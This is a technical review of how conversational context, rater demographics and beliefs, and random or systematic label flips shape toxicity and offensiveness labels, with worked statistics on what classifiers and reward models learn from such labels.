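The previous comment can make a reply look more or less offensive. In an example from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), "Keep the hell out" looks hostile on its own, but the previous comment asked for the title of a "hell out" movie. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) gives the harmless-looking "Found the short guy!", which answers a complaint about other people's height. Both studies compared ratings of the same comments with and without the previous comment, as *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) had done. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) showed raters all the earlier tweets they could retrieve.

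| Experiment | Texts | Labels that differed | Main direction when raters saw the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | More toxic (9 of 13 changes) |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | 13% | Less abusive (81% of changes) |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | 5.3% | Less toxic |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit comments | About 38% | Out of "neutral", into hate or replies opposing hate |

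None of these experiments had a second group rate the comments without the conversation, so some of the changes are surely random flips. Menini and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how many. They used three raters per tweet from the same pool in both conditions, three months apart. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) reports 1,070 changed labels, about 870 away from "abusive" and 200 towards it. Random flips should move about equal numbers each way, so they can account for at most about 400 of the changes, or 38%. The conversation is the obvious explanation for the remaining 600 or more.

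One member of Anuchitanukul's team also read all the tweets whose labels changed, and judged that the conversation was needed in 55% of cases and that raters had misjudged the tweet in another 31%, where the label should not have depended on the conversation. The remaining 14% were unclear. This is one person's reading, but the 45% of changes not attributed to context is close to the 38% estimated from the direction of the flips.

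Much of the effect of context on tweet ratings seems to come from swearing. The correlation between profanity and the label "abusive" fell from 0.77 to 0.39 when raters could see the conversation, presumably because they could tell when friends were joking. The proportion of tweets labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. Menini and colleagues also report that longer conversations led to fewer abusive labels (12% with one earlier tweet, 6% with six or more), but much of that gap reflects the kinds of tweet found in long threads, since the rates for the same groups were 20% and 14% when raters saw no conversation.

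On Wikipedia the effect went the other way, though the 13 changes among 250 comments are too few to establish a direction. The same team found stronger evidence in a larger comparison, where raters called 59 of 10,000 comments toxic without the conversation, and 151 of another 10,000 when they could see the previous comment and the discussion title. Few Wikipedia comments look toxic by themselves, so context can make only a few seem harmless, and it may reveal some hidden insults. However, to make sure that raters read the previous comment, the team also asked them whether it was less, more or equally toxic, and that question could have made them more alert to toxicity.

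Xenos and colleagues found that the share of raters calling a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. They describe this as consistent with the Wikipedia study, which found the opposite. Their comparison is also less controlled than Menini's, because they compared the original Civil Comments ratings with those of new raters chosen for high accuracy. They report ten original raters per comment and five new ones. For a comment that few people find toxic, ten raters are nearly twice as likely as five to include at least one who calls it toxic. That alone could make falls up to twice as common as rises, and the observed ratio was 2.5. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, count only four raters for most comments in the same dataset, which would largely remove this problem.

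Labels changed far more often in the Reddit experiment, partly because it used three categories and selected conversations containing hate words. The third category was counter-hate, a reply that challenges or condemns hate. Of the comments that raters labelled counter-hate when they saw the previous comment, 55.1% had been labelled neutral without it and 18.7% had been labelled hate. Of those labelled hate with the previous comment, 34.2% had been labelled neutral without it. (The paper's text describes these figures in the opposite direction, which is incompatible with its overall label counts.) Weighted by those counts, the table's percentages imply that about 38% of labels changed, although the share of comments labelled hate rose only from about 25% to 28%. A classifier trained on the labels made without context would often learn to treat objections to hate as hate.

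Seeing more of a conversation can also bias raters. Yue and Vance reanalysed the replies that Xenos and colleagues had collected. Raters who saw only the reply were 2.48 times as likely to call it toxic if the comment it answered was toxic than if it was not, and raters who saw both were 3.36 times as likely. Some replies to toxic comments are worse once the reader knows what they endorse, but a hostile comment may also make an innocent reply seem worse, much as one item in a batch can affect the rating of the next. In Anuchitanukul's classification, 10% of the rating changes in the tweet data were errors that raters made after seeing the conversation.

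On balance, context probably improves labels. In a two-round rating experiment, Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech*, found that context improved label quality. *ModelCitizens* (2025) finds that both added conversation and the rater's own group affect toxicity ratings. Raters still disagree when they have context. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset of Reddit threads in six languages, raters saw each comment in its thread, and their kappa for toxicity ranged from 0.32 to 0.60.

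### Do classifiers improve when they see the conversation?

Early results from giving classifiers context were discouraging. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several classifiers on the Wikipedia comments and gave some of the classifiers the previous comment too. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. Guessing gives 50%. BERT, a widely used language model, scored 73.5% with or without the previous comment when trained on labels made with context. Perspective rose from 79.3% to 81.9%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

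This experiment was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. Only 60% of each dataset was used for training, which included about 35 toxic comments from the set rated alone and about 90 from the set rated in context. Each test set contained about 30 toxic comments. Even fewer toxic comments depended on the conversation for their meaning, so the classifiers had very few relevant examples to learn from.

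*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that Menini and colleagues' classifiers did worse with conversational context. The labels may explain part of the drop. When raters saw tweets in isolation, their labels followed profanity closely, so a classifier could score well by spotting swear words. When raters saw the context, they labeled fewer tweets abusive and their labels followed profanity less closely, which made the labels harder to predict. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the conversation was useless.

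Later experiments with more suitable data found gains from context. Yu and colleagues report significantly better results when neural networks receive the previous comment. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (Pérez, Luque and colleagues, 2022) used 56,869 Spanish-language replies to tweets by Argentine news outlets. Raters always saw the news article, and about 15% of the replies were labelled hateful by majority vote. The team then trained a Spanish version of BERT with different amounts of context.

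| What the classifier received | F1 for hateful replies |
|---|---|
| The reply alone | 65.5 |
| The reply and the outlet's tweet | 69.7 |
| The reply, the tweet and the full article | 68.1 |

Adding context raised the classifier's F1 by 17 points for hatred of criminals and by 12 for hatred of LGBTI people, but by much less for attacks on appearance or politics. Pérez and colleagues did not collect labels without context, so their experiment shows how much a classifier gains from seeing the context its raters saw, but not how much that context changed the ratings.

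If raters see the conversation and the classifier does not, "Keep the hell out" can be labeled toxic in one training example and harmless in another. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so it can only learn an average, however much data it is given. If raters work without the conversation, the classifier learns their misreadings. Xenos and colleagues found that Perspective's error grew as comments became more sensitive to context, which they attribute to its training on comments rated alone. Giving Perspective the previous comment reduced the error on the sensitive comments but made no visible difference over the whole dataset. Most systems still judge comments in isolation, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026).

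Showing every rater the full conversation would be expensive and often unnecessary, so Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which comments people would rate differently after seeing the previous comment. They compared 250 comments chosen with the model to 250 random ones. The chosen comments were more sensitive to context, and raters more often said that the previous comment had helped them.

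## How much depends on who the raters are?

Demographic groups rate some texts very differently, occasionally by 30 percentage points or more, but a rater's age, gender or race predicts their ratings poorly. In most datasets of offensiveness ratings, these variables explain less than 10% of the variation. The direction of a group difference also depends on the text. In one dataset, non-Asian raters tended to see less harm than Asian raters did in posts about Asian people, while non-Black raters tended to see more harm than Black raters did in posts about Black people. Nearly all of this evidence is about labels rather than the classifiers and reward models trained on them.

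### Beliefs and identity

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 American crowd workers rate 15 hand-picked posts for offensiveness and racism on five-point scales. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. The raters also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists. The table gives the correlation between each characteristic and the average offensiveness score a rater gave (n.s. = not significant).

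| Rater characteristic | Anti-Black posts | African American English | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | n.s. | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | n.s. | 0.25 |

Race mattered much less than beliefs. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 and white raters 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Since 13% of the raters were Black, that gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, so race accounts for about 1% of the variation in raters' averages on these posts, compared with about 26% (0.51²) for the racist-beliefs scale. The link with beliefs is partly circular, though, because someone who denies racial inequality on a questionnaire is unlikely to be offended by "Where is white history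 month?", a question in one of the anti-Black posts.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters for each post. The link between racist beliefs and lower offensiveness ratings for anti-Black posts was still significant but looked weaker than in the first study (a coefficient of −0.13), probably in part because this analysis used single ratings instead of averages over five posts. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21). The two studies suggest that a more conservative rater pool would label anti-Black posts as less toxic and posts in African American English as more toxic. The rater's race made no significant difference to ratings of African American English in either study.

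Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low (p = 0.056). The team suggests that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of these posts as the first group does. A correlation can't show underestimation, because it would be the same if Perspective scored every post 0.2 higher.

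### A hundred raters per conversation

The usual three to five raters per item are too few to compare groups on a single text. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of chatbot conversations with far more raters. One has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in the United States and India. The other is the set of 350 conversations that Oesterling and colleagues analysed. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of its 123 American raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The conversations are unusually provocative because the people who wrote them were trying to get an unsafe reply.

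*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% found this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so a few gaps of this size would appear by chance among 350 conversations, but the history of lynching is a good reason to think this one is real.

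Over the whole dataset, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but some combinations mattered. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but is inconsistent about its direction. In the results, older raters give fewer "safe" ratings, but in the discussion, younger raters choose "unsafe" more often. The regression's predictors explain 28% of the variation, but not all of them are demographic. They include the phase of data collection, which was associated with the largest differences and involved different conversations as well as different people.

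Expertise made more difference than any demographic variable. A safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority for 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Random flips should go both ways about equally often, so they might explain 8 of the 34 points. The other 26 look like a systematic difference between the experts and the crowd. The experts came from the group that writes the rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy that the crowd understood differently.

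### Members of the targeted group and outsiders

*ModelCitizens* compares toxicity ratings from members of the group a post is about with ratings from outsiders. Its 828 American raters judged 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, and 4,302 versions of those posts with a surrounding conversation. Three members and three outsiders rated each one from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group, and scores above 3 counted as toxic. The two panels' labels differed for 27.5% of posts.

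Raters outside the group a post was about called posts toxic more often overall than members of that group did, especially posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. Outsiders also rated posts about Black people as more toxic than members did. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, disagreements went in both directions about equally.

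Two panels of three raters will often disagree even if all six people come from the same group, so the 27.5% should be compared with a baseline. The dataset allows a rough estimate of that baseline. About 40% of its posts are toxic, and alpha averages 0.36 across the eight target groups. If the chance of a "toxic" rating varies from post to post according to a beta distribution that matches those two figures, two panels from one population would reach different majority labels on about 23% of posts. Group membership may therefore add only four or five percentage points. The consistent direction of the disagreement for some target groups is better evidence of a real difference than the total.

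GPT-4o wrote the added conversations, giving each post a harmful context and a benign one. With context, members and outsiders disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people and more about posts on the other six groups. Context tended to change labels from benign to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to benign for the other groups. These changes are hard to attribute to context alone, because raters always judged the posts without context first, and people change some answers when they judge something a second time.

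The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with public weights, to classify the posts, training a separate version on each of three sets of labels. They tested each version on 669 posts, using the members' labels as the correct answers.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Both groups' combined | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

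Outsiders' labels produced almost three quarters of the improvement. The model trained on members' labels beat the one trained on combined labels by only two posts, perhaps because combining six ratings removes more random flips. The test also favours the model trained on members' labels, and no matching test used outsiders' labels. Training on this dataset helped. The best existing system tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 69.7%, and Perspective reached 58.6%. For posts with context, the fine-tuned model scored 74.5% and o4-mini 65.2%. Other teams, including Nitesh Goyal and colleagues in 2022, have trained classifiers on separate rater pools.

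### How much does group membership explain?

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used regression to divide the variation in ten datasets between the text and what was known about the rater. Four of the ten appear here, with a question from an election survey for comparison.

| What people answered | Explained by rater variables | Explained by the text |
|---|---|---|
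| Toxicity, posts of Sap and colleagues | 4.5% | 57% |
| Offensiveness, Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29% |
| Toxicity, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* | 10.6% | 24% |
| Social bias, posts from several sites | 3.1% | 73% |
| Presidential vote, 2012 | 71.9% | – |

Such variables can predict some answers very well, as the vote shows. But the datasets record different things about their raters, and the one with the highest figure for toxicity also covers attitudes and online behaviour.

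This regression can understate the role of groups because it gives each variable the same effect on every text. If conservatives rate anti-Black posts lower and African American English higher, the two effects partly cancel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, avoid some of this by measuring variation within each text. They divide a rating into three parts:

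rating = baseline for the text + group's shift on that text + individual remainder

No single demographic variable explained more than 1.7% of the variation in ratings of the same text in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE, an international dataset of toxicity ratings. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Wang and colleagues also found that giving language models each rater's demographic profile barely improved their predictions of individual answers, though it did improve their estimates of the share of raters who would find a text offensive.

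Much of the remainder seems to be personal habit. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) repeated an earlier analysis of POPQUORN that had found significant effects of age, race, gender and education. The earlier analysis treated about 13,000 ratings as independent, although they came from only 262 people. When the new analysis accounted for each person's general strictness, none of those effects remained significant. The estimates hardly changed, but they became much less certain. For example, raters aged 60 to 64 still scored comments about 0.19 points higher than the comparison group, but the standard error rose from 0.05 to 0.18. A sample of 262 people is therefore too small to settle whether the groups differ.

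The same standard errors give a rough measure of personal strictness. They grew by a factor of about 3.55, and each person rated about 50 comments. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings by one person, after allowing for the comments themselves, then

√(1 + 49ρ) ≈ 3.55, so ρ ≈ 0.24

Stable differences between people would thus make up about a quarter of the variation left after accounting for the text, many times the share of any demographic variable. (This ρ is a correlation, not the rater habit ρᵢ in Chew and colleagues' model.)

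Maurer and colleagues also analysed three larger datasets, where the only rater characteristics with a consistent effect of their own were one measure of moral values and opinions about the particular comment, such as whether it should be removed. Those opinions are almost a second rating of the same text. Several other characteristics had an effect only in combination with certain content. For instance, women may give higher ratings to texts with slurs about prostitution.

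Better information about raters can explain more of the variation in their judgments. *iNews* (2025) measured how strongly people reacted to news posts. The posts alone explained 13.1% of the variation, and adding detailed rater variables raised this to 28.6%. Adding only each rater's identity instead raised it to 31.7%. These figures may not carry over to judgments of offensiveness, since emotional reactions may be more personal. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) links hate-speech judgments to age and personality, but its 170 raters saw only one hateful post and one neutral post in each survey.

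### A reliable difference that predicts little

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B rate the same post, and 45% of A and 55% of B call it toxic. The gap of 10 points is 4.5 standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. Yet someone who guessed each person's answer from their group would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With two groups of equal size, the share of variation that membership explains is

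(gap / 2)² / total variance = 0.05² / 0.25 = 1%

Two people from the same group would agree 50.5% of the time, and two from different groups 49.5%.

The same formula can convert variance explained into a gap between groups. Pairs of raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time in the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, which implies a variance of about 0.165 within each text. If a demographic variable divided raters into two equal groups and explained 1.7% of that variance, the groups would typically differ by about 10 percentage points. If it explained 6.2%, they would differ by about 20. Gaps of that size can change many majority labels, even though the percentages of variance explained look negligible.

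### Whose ratings should count?

One response is to give more weight to raters from the group a text targets. They have more experience of such remarks and the harm that follows, and they may recognise a reclaimed slur that outsiders would misread. *ModelCitizens* treats their labels as correct because its raters judged whether a post would be toxic to the target group, and members could consult their own reactions while outsiders had to guess. For posts about women or LGBTQ+ people, relying on members' labels would often mean flagging less.

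Group membership gives a rater's judgment less authority when the question is whether a text breaks a written policy. Members of a group also differ in how they see the harm, and three of them can't represent everyone, as *ModelCitizens* acknowledges. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, beliefs about hate speech separated raters far more than race did.

The other response is to treat disagreement as mainly individual. If group membership explains only a few percent of the variation, two pools of raters balanced by age, gender and race will still produce quite different labels. Maurer and colleagues tested something close to this by splitting D3CODE's 4,309 raters into two demographically similar halves. Only about 50% of the effects they found in one half also appeared in the other. This somewhat exaggerates the instability, since an effect just strong enough to pass their threshold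 would pass it only about half the time in a new sample.

Both positions can be right, because the first concerns validity and the second reliability. They conflict mainly over how to spend a limited budget. Maurer and colleagues suggest spending it selectively, for example by having many women of different backgrounds rate texts that contain slurs against women. Homan and colleagues recommend large, varied pools of raters and, if the budget is tight, having more people rate each text while each person rates fewer texts.

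### Redrawing a panel of three

When a dataset has three raters per item, replacing them changes many labels, even if the new raters come from the same group. The post that 45% of group A and 55% of group B call toxic is an extreme case because opinion is so evenly divided. The table shows how often two separate panels would give it different majority labels.

| Raters per panel | Both panels from group A | One panel from each group |
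|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 51% |
| 25 | 42% | 58% |
| 101 | 26% | 74% |

With three raters, the label on this post is close to a coin toss, and changing the group hardly affects how often it flips. But over 10,000 posts like this one, panels of three from group A would label about 43% toxic, and panels from group B about 57%.

A demographic quota can prevent such a shift if it covers the groups that actually differ, but it does much less to reduce the flips. Fixing the mix of raters removes only the variation between groups, which is at most 6.2% of the variation in the datasets that Wang and colleagues examined. When three ratings are averaged, this helps about as much as using 3.2 raters instead of three.

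A quota that mirrors the population also gives a targeted minority little influence over the labels. If 13% of the pool is Black, as in the first study by Sap and colleagues, about 66% of randomly drawn panels of three will have no Black rater, and only 5% will have a Black majority. A team that wants the targeted group's views to decide the label has to assign raters based on which group each post targets.

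## When does a change in labels change the trained model?

A model trained on enough ratings reproduces the average label that raters give to each kind of text. Random label flips pull its scores towards the middle, which changes decisions at some thresholds but not others. The model also learns any shift shared across raters and any flips concentrated on a recognisable kind of text, and collecting more data under the same conditions only makes it reproduce these errors more exactly. These conclusions follow from short derivations, and some depend on assumptions that don't hold for offensiveness ratings.

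### What a classifier learns from split labels

Suppose that raters call a certain kind of comment toxic a share q of the time, and the classifier gives every such comment the score s. The usual training loss for these comments averages

−q ln(s) − (1 − q) ln(1 − s)

which is smallest when s = q. A q of 0.4 could mean that four raters in ten are firmly offended, or that every rater wavers. The classifier learns 0.4 either way.

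This averaging works across similar comments as well as across the raters of one comment. A thousand similar comments with one rating each can teach the classifier about as much as a thousand ratings of a single comment. This assumes that the classifier can tell this kind of comment from others, and that the developer stops training before the classifier memorises individual labels.

### Random flips

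Let p be the share of raters whose settled view is that a text is toxic, and suppose that each label flips with probability e, whatever the text. A "toxic" label can come from an unflipped "toxic" or a flipped "not toxic", so

learned score = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

With a flip rate of 20%, the scores are:

| Settled view "toxic" (p) | Learned score |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 |
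| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 |

Randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels doesn't change decisions made at a threshold of 0.5, as long as e is below one half. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that the learned score minus 0.5 equals (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5), where p is the share of people who find the text toxic, so it has the same sign as p − 0.5. But the flips do change decisions at a threshold of 0.8. If e is 0.2, a text at p = 0.9 scores 0.74, and a text that everyone finds toxic scores only 0.80. A comment system that acts on scores above 0.8, the default in Coral Project's manual, would flag nothing.

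*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) includes a theorem that shows how far the threshold has to move. If labels flip at rate e, the operator must use t + e(1 − 2t) to reproduce the decisions that a threshold t would give without flips. At a flip rate of 20%, a threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.68. Only t = 0.5 needs no correction, and operators rarely know e. Even a flip rate of 15%, at which raters would repeat about three answers in four, lowers the text at p = 0.9 to 0.78, below the original threshold of 0.8.

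Most reports that neural networks tolerate heavy label noise concern which class scores highest. With two classes, that means a threshold of 0.5. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, as long as the correct label was still slightly more common than any other. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves a similar result for labels flipped at random and leaves flips that depend on the content to future work. Neither result guarantees that decisions made at a different threshold, such as 0.8, are robust to label noise.

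Flips also make data less informative. For models trained on preferences, *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives an error bound that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, and shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. At a flip rate of 20%, achieving the same bound as with no flips takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many comparisons.

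### Flips concentrated on certain texts

Real flips may be more common for some texts than others, and may go mostly one way. Let a be the rate at which "toxic" labels become "not toxic" for a given kind of text, and b the rate of the reverse. Then

learned score = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

For example, a classifier might be trained on comments in a dialect that many raters misread. Raters who understand the dialect would call a certain comment toxic 20% of the time (p = 0.2). Other raters mistake its banter for an insult, which flips 40% of the "not toxic" labels (b = 0.4) and none of the "toxic" ones (a = 0). The classifier then learns to score the comment 0.52, but it scores an equally mild comment in a dialect that raters understand 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags only the first comment. The classifier can recognise the dialect from its words and learns a separate average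 for it, so the errors do not cancel in training.

The mistake is not detectable from the labels alone, because a score of 0.52 could equally come from a comment that 52% of raters sincerely find toxic. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that, for most classification problems, the correct decision rule cannot be recovered from noisy labels if the flip rates are unknown.

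A model can also fail when the average flip rate is low. If 5% of the training texts are in the dialect and 60% of their labels flip in either direction, the rate for the whole dataset is only 3%. Yet a comment in the dialect with p = 0.1 gets a score of 0.58. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of failure in experiments with artificial data. Every trial used the same inputs, with five training runs per setting. Uniform flips did little harm until they reached a tipping point, which is 50% for two classes. When the flips were concentrated on points far from the true boundary between classes, accuracy fell significantly with 10% or 20% of labels flipped.

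Menon and colleagues prove that label flip rates can vary from text to text without changing decisions at a 0.5 threshold, as long as flips in both directions are equally likely and the rate stays below one half for every text. The ranking of texts may still change. For example, a comment with p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 30% scores 0.66, while one with p = 0.75 and a flip rate of 5% scores 0.725, so the less toxic comment ranks higher.

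The ranking also stays the same if flips are most common where opinion is evenly divided and become steadily rarer as agreement increases. This pattern is plausible for human raters. Menon and colleagues tested this kind of flipping on handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly changing the labels of those easiest to confuse. A linear classifier still got 94% of clean test digits right with 30% of the labels flipped, but only 69% with 45% flipped.

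### Shared shifts

To see how much a shared shift matters, suppose that many teams rate the same text on a 100-point scale, each with its own instructions and k raters. Across teams,

variance of the mean rating = shared variance + individual variance / k

Adding raters to a team reduces only the second part, the variation among individual raters. Suppose the instructions shift a team's ratings with a standard deviation of 5 points, and individual raters vary around their team's average with a standard deviation of 20 points.

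| Raters per team (k) | Standard deviation of the mean | Variance due to the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | 6% |
| 3 | 12.6 | 16% |
| 10 | 8.1 | 38% |
| 100 | 5.4 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 98% |

Adding raters cannot bring the standard deviation below 5. A team with 100 raters would also underestimate its uncertainty. All its ratings contain the same shift, so it would calculate a standard error of only 20/√100 = 2 points from its own data.

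Chance error in the ratings can hide a change in labels during training when there are few examples. Suppose new instructions raise the chance of an "offensive" rating from 0.45 to 0.55 for one kind of comment. If the training set has 100 such comments, each rated once, their average rating has a chance error of about 5 percentage points, which could hide much of the shift. With 10,000 comments, the error is about half a point, and the classifier learns the 10-point shift almost exactly.

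A shift shared by all the raters of a text can still mostly cancel in training. An effect of batch position in the experiment by Beck and colleagues would be such a shift. The team shuffled the batches, so a tweet's position should have been unrelated to its wording, and a classifier trained on thousands of tweets would average early and late positions together. It would keep only the overall leniency, around 2 percentage points for offensive language if the estimated 4.5-point decline over the batch is real.

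### Majority vote

If each rater has an independent chance q of calling a text offensive, a majority of three does so with probability

3q² − 2q³

As with the panels drawn from two groups, a 10-point shift in q, from 0.45 to 0.55, becomes a 15-point shift in the label's probability, from about 0.425 to 0.575. Larger panels magnify the shift further, as long as opinion on the text is close to evenly divided.

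| Raters | Label "offensive" at q = 0.45 | At q = 0.55 | At q = 0.05 | At q = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 43% | 57% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 25 | 31% | 69% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% | about 0% | about 0% |

The last two columns show an equally large shift for a text that few people find offensive. Majority voting almost eliminates this shift, because a few extra votes rarely produce a majority. With three raters, majority voting amplifies a small shift if q is between about 0.21 and 0.79 and shrinks it outside that range. A soft label shifts by 10 points in every case, so it is less sensitive than a majority vote when q is near 0.5 and more sensitive when q is far from 0.5.

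A classifier trained on majority labels learns the probability that most of a panel will find a text offensive, which can be far from the share of people who do. If 60% of raters find a text offensive, panels of 25 will label it offensive 85% of the time, and the classifier will learn to score it 0.85. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove for a simple model that the slope of the scores, on the log-odds scale, grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters. Training on all the individual labels keeps the scores calibrated, meaning that they match the share of raters who find a text offensive. Cheng and colleagues also show that majority labels carry useful information mainly on texts where opinion is nearly even, and that larger panels narrow that range.

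Cheng and colleagues find that training on majority votes can locate the boundary more reliably than training on every label when the model's assumptions about raters are wrong, for instance because some raters are more erratic than others. Majority voting also partly corrects random label flips. With a 20% flip rate, the text at p = 0.9 gets 0.74 from individual labels but 0.83 from majorities of three, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.8 flags it only if trained on the majorities.

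### Reward models

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, so the formula for random flips also applies here. If 80% of raters prefer response B to response A and 20% of choices are flipped at random, the observed share preferring B is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 68%. B still scores higher, but the Bradley-Terry score gap falls from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75.

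Strong preferences lose the most:

| Raters who prefer B | Share after 20% flips | Gap without flips | Gap with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If 20% of labels are flipped and a pair is fitted directly, the gap between its two scores cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Even when nearly all annotators reject a vicious reply, the gap is therefore smaller than an 80% preference would produce without flips.

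The shrunken gaps also become inconsistent with each other. If 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 94% should prefer A to C. After flips, the two smaller gaps add up to 1.51, but the direct comparison of A with C, now at 76%, implies a gap of only 1.18. No set of scores satisfies all three comparisons, so the reward model can only approximate them. Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this distortion with a modified loss that restores the original log-odds on average, if the developer knows the flip rate or can tune it.

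Smaller score gaps weaken the later training of the language model. In the standard set-up, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of one response over another by exp(score gap / β), where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the starting model. Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to write either response. When the trained model wrote one of the two, it would choose the preferred response 94% of the time without flips and 82% of the time with them.

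Small gaps between scores can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model barely separates the responses a language model is likely to write, the language model improves slowly, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The paper's lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so halving every gap would raise the bound by a factor of about 1.6. Developers commonly normalise scores, which reverses a uniform shrinking of the gaps, and they can also lower β.

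Neither remedy works when flips shrink one part of the score more than another. Suppose a score is roughly the sum of a part for helpfulness and a part for inoffensiveness, learned from different comparisons, and only the inoffensiveness comparisons contain flips. A reply that gains 1.00 for helpfulness and loses 1.39 for being offensive scores worse than a plain alternative. If flips reduce the penalty to 0.75, the reply scores better than the alternative, and training will favour it. So if flips are more common in judgments of offence than of helpfulness, a reward model could underrate offence even if it correctly ranks every pair that differs only in offensiveness.

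Shuffling the positions of responses can turn a habit of choosing the left one into random label noise. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, flips towards one position have the same effect on training as random flips. If the team shuffles positions and raters pick the left response without reading 20% of the time, half of those picks will be correct by chance, so the random flip rate is 10%. A habit of choosing the longer or more cautious response is a shared shift, which shuffling does not remove.

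### Which assumptions fail for offensiveness?

Noisy-label theory usually assumes that noise corrupts a correct label. People can disagree about offence without anyone being mistaken, so p has to mean the share of a particular rater pool who hold a settled view under a particular instrument. The formulas still work, but p changes with the pool and instrument, and no theorem determines which p a classifier should learn. Chew and colleagues add that simple flip models remain in use partly because researchers understand little about how labelling errors arise.

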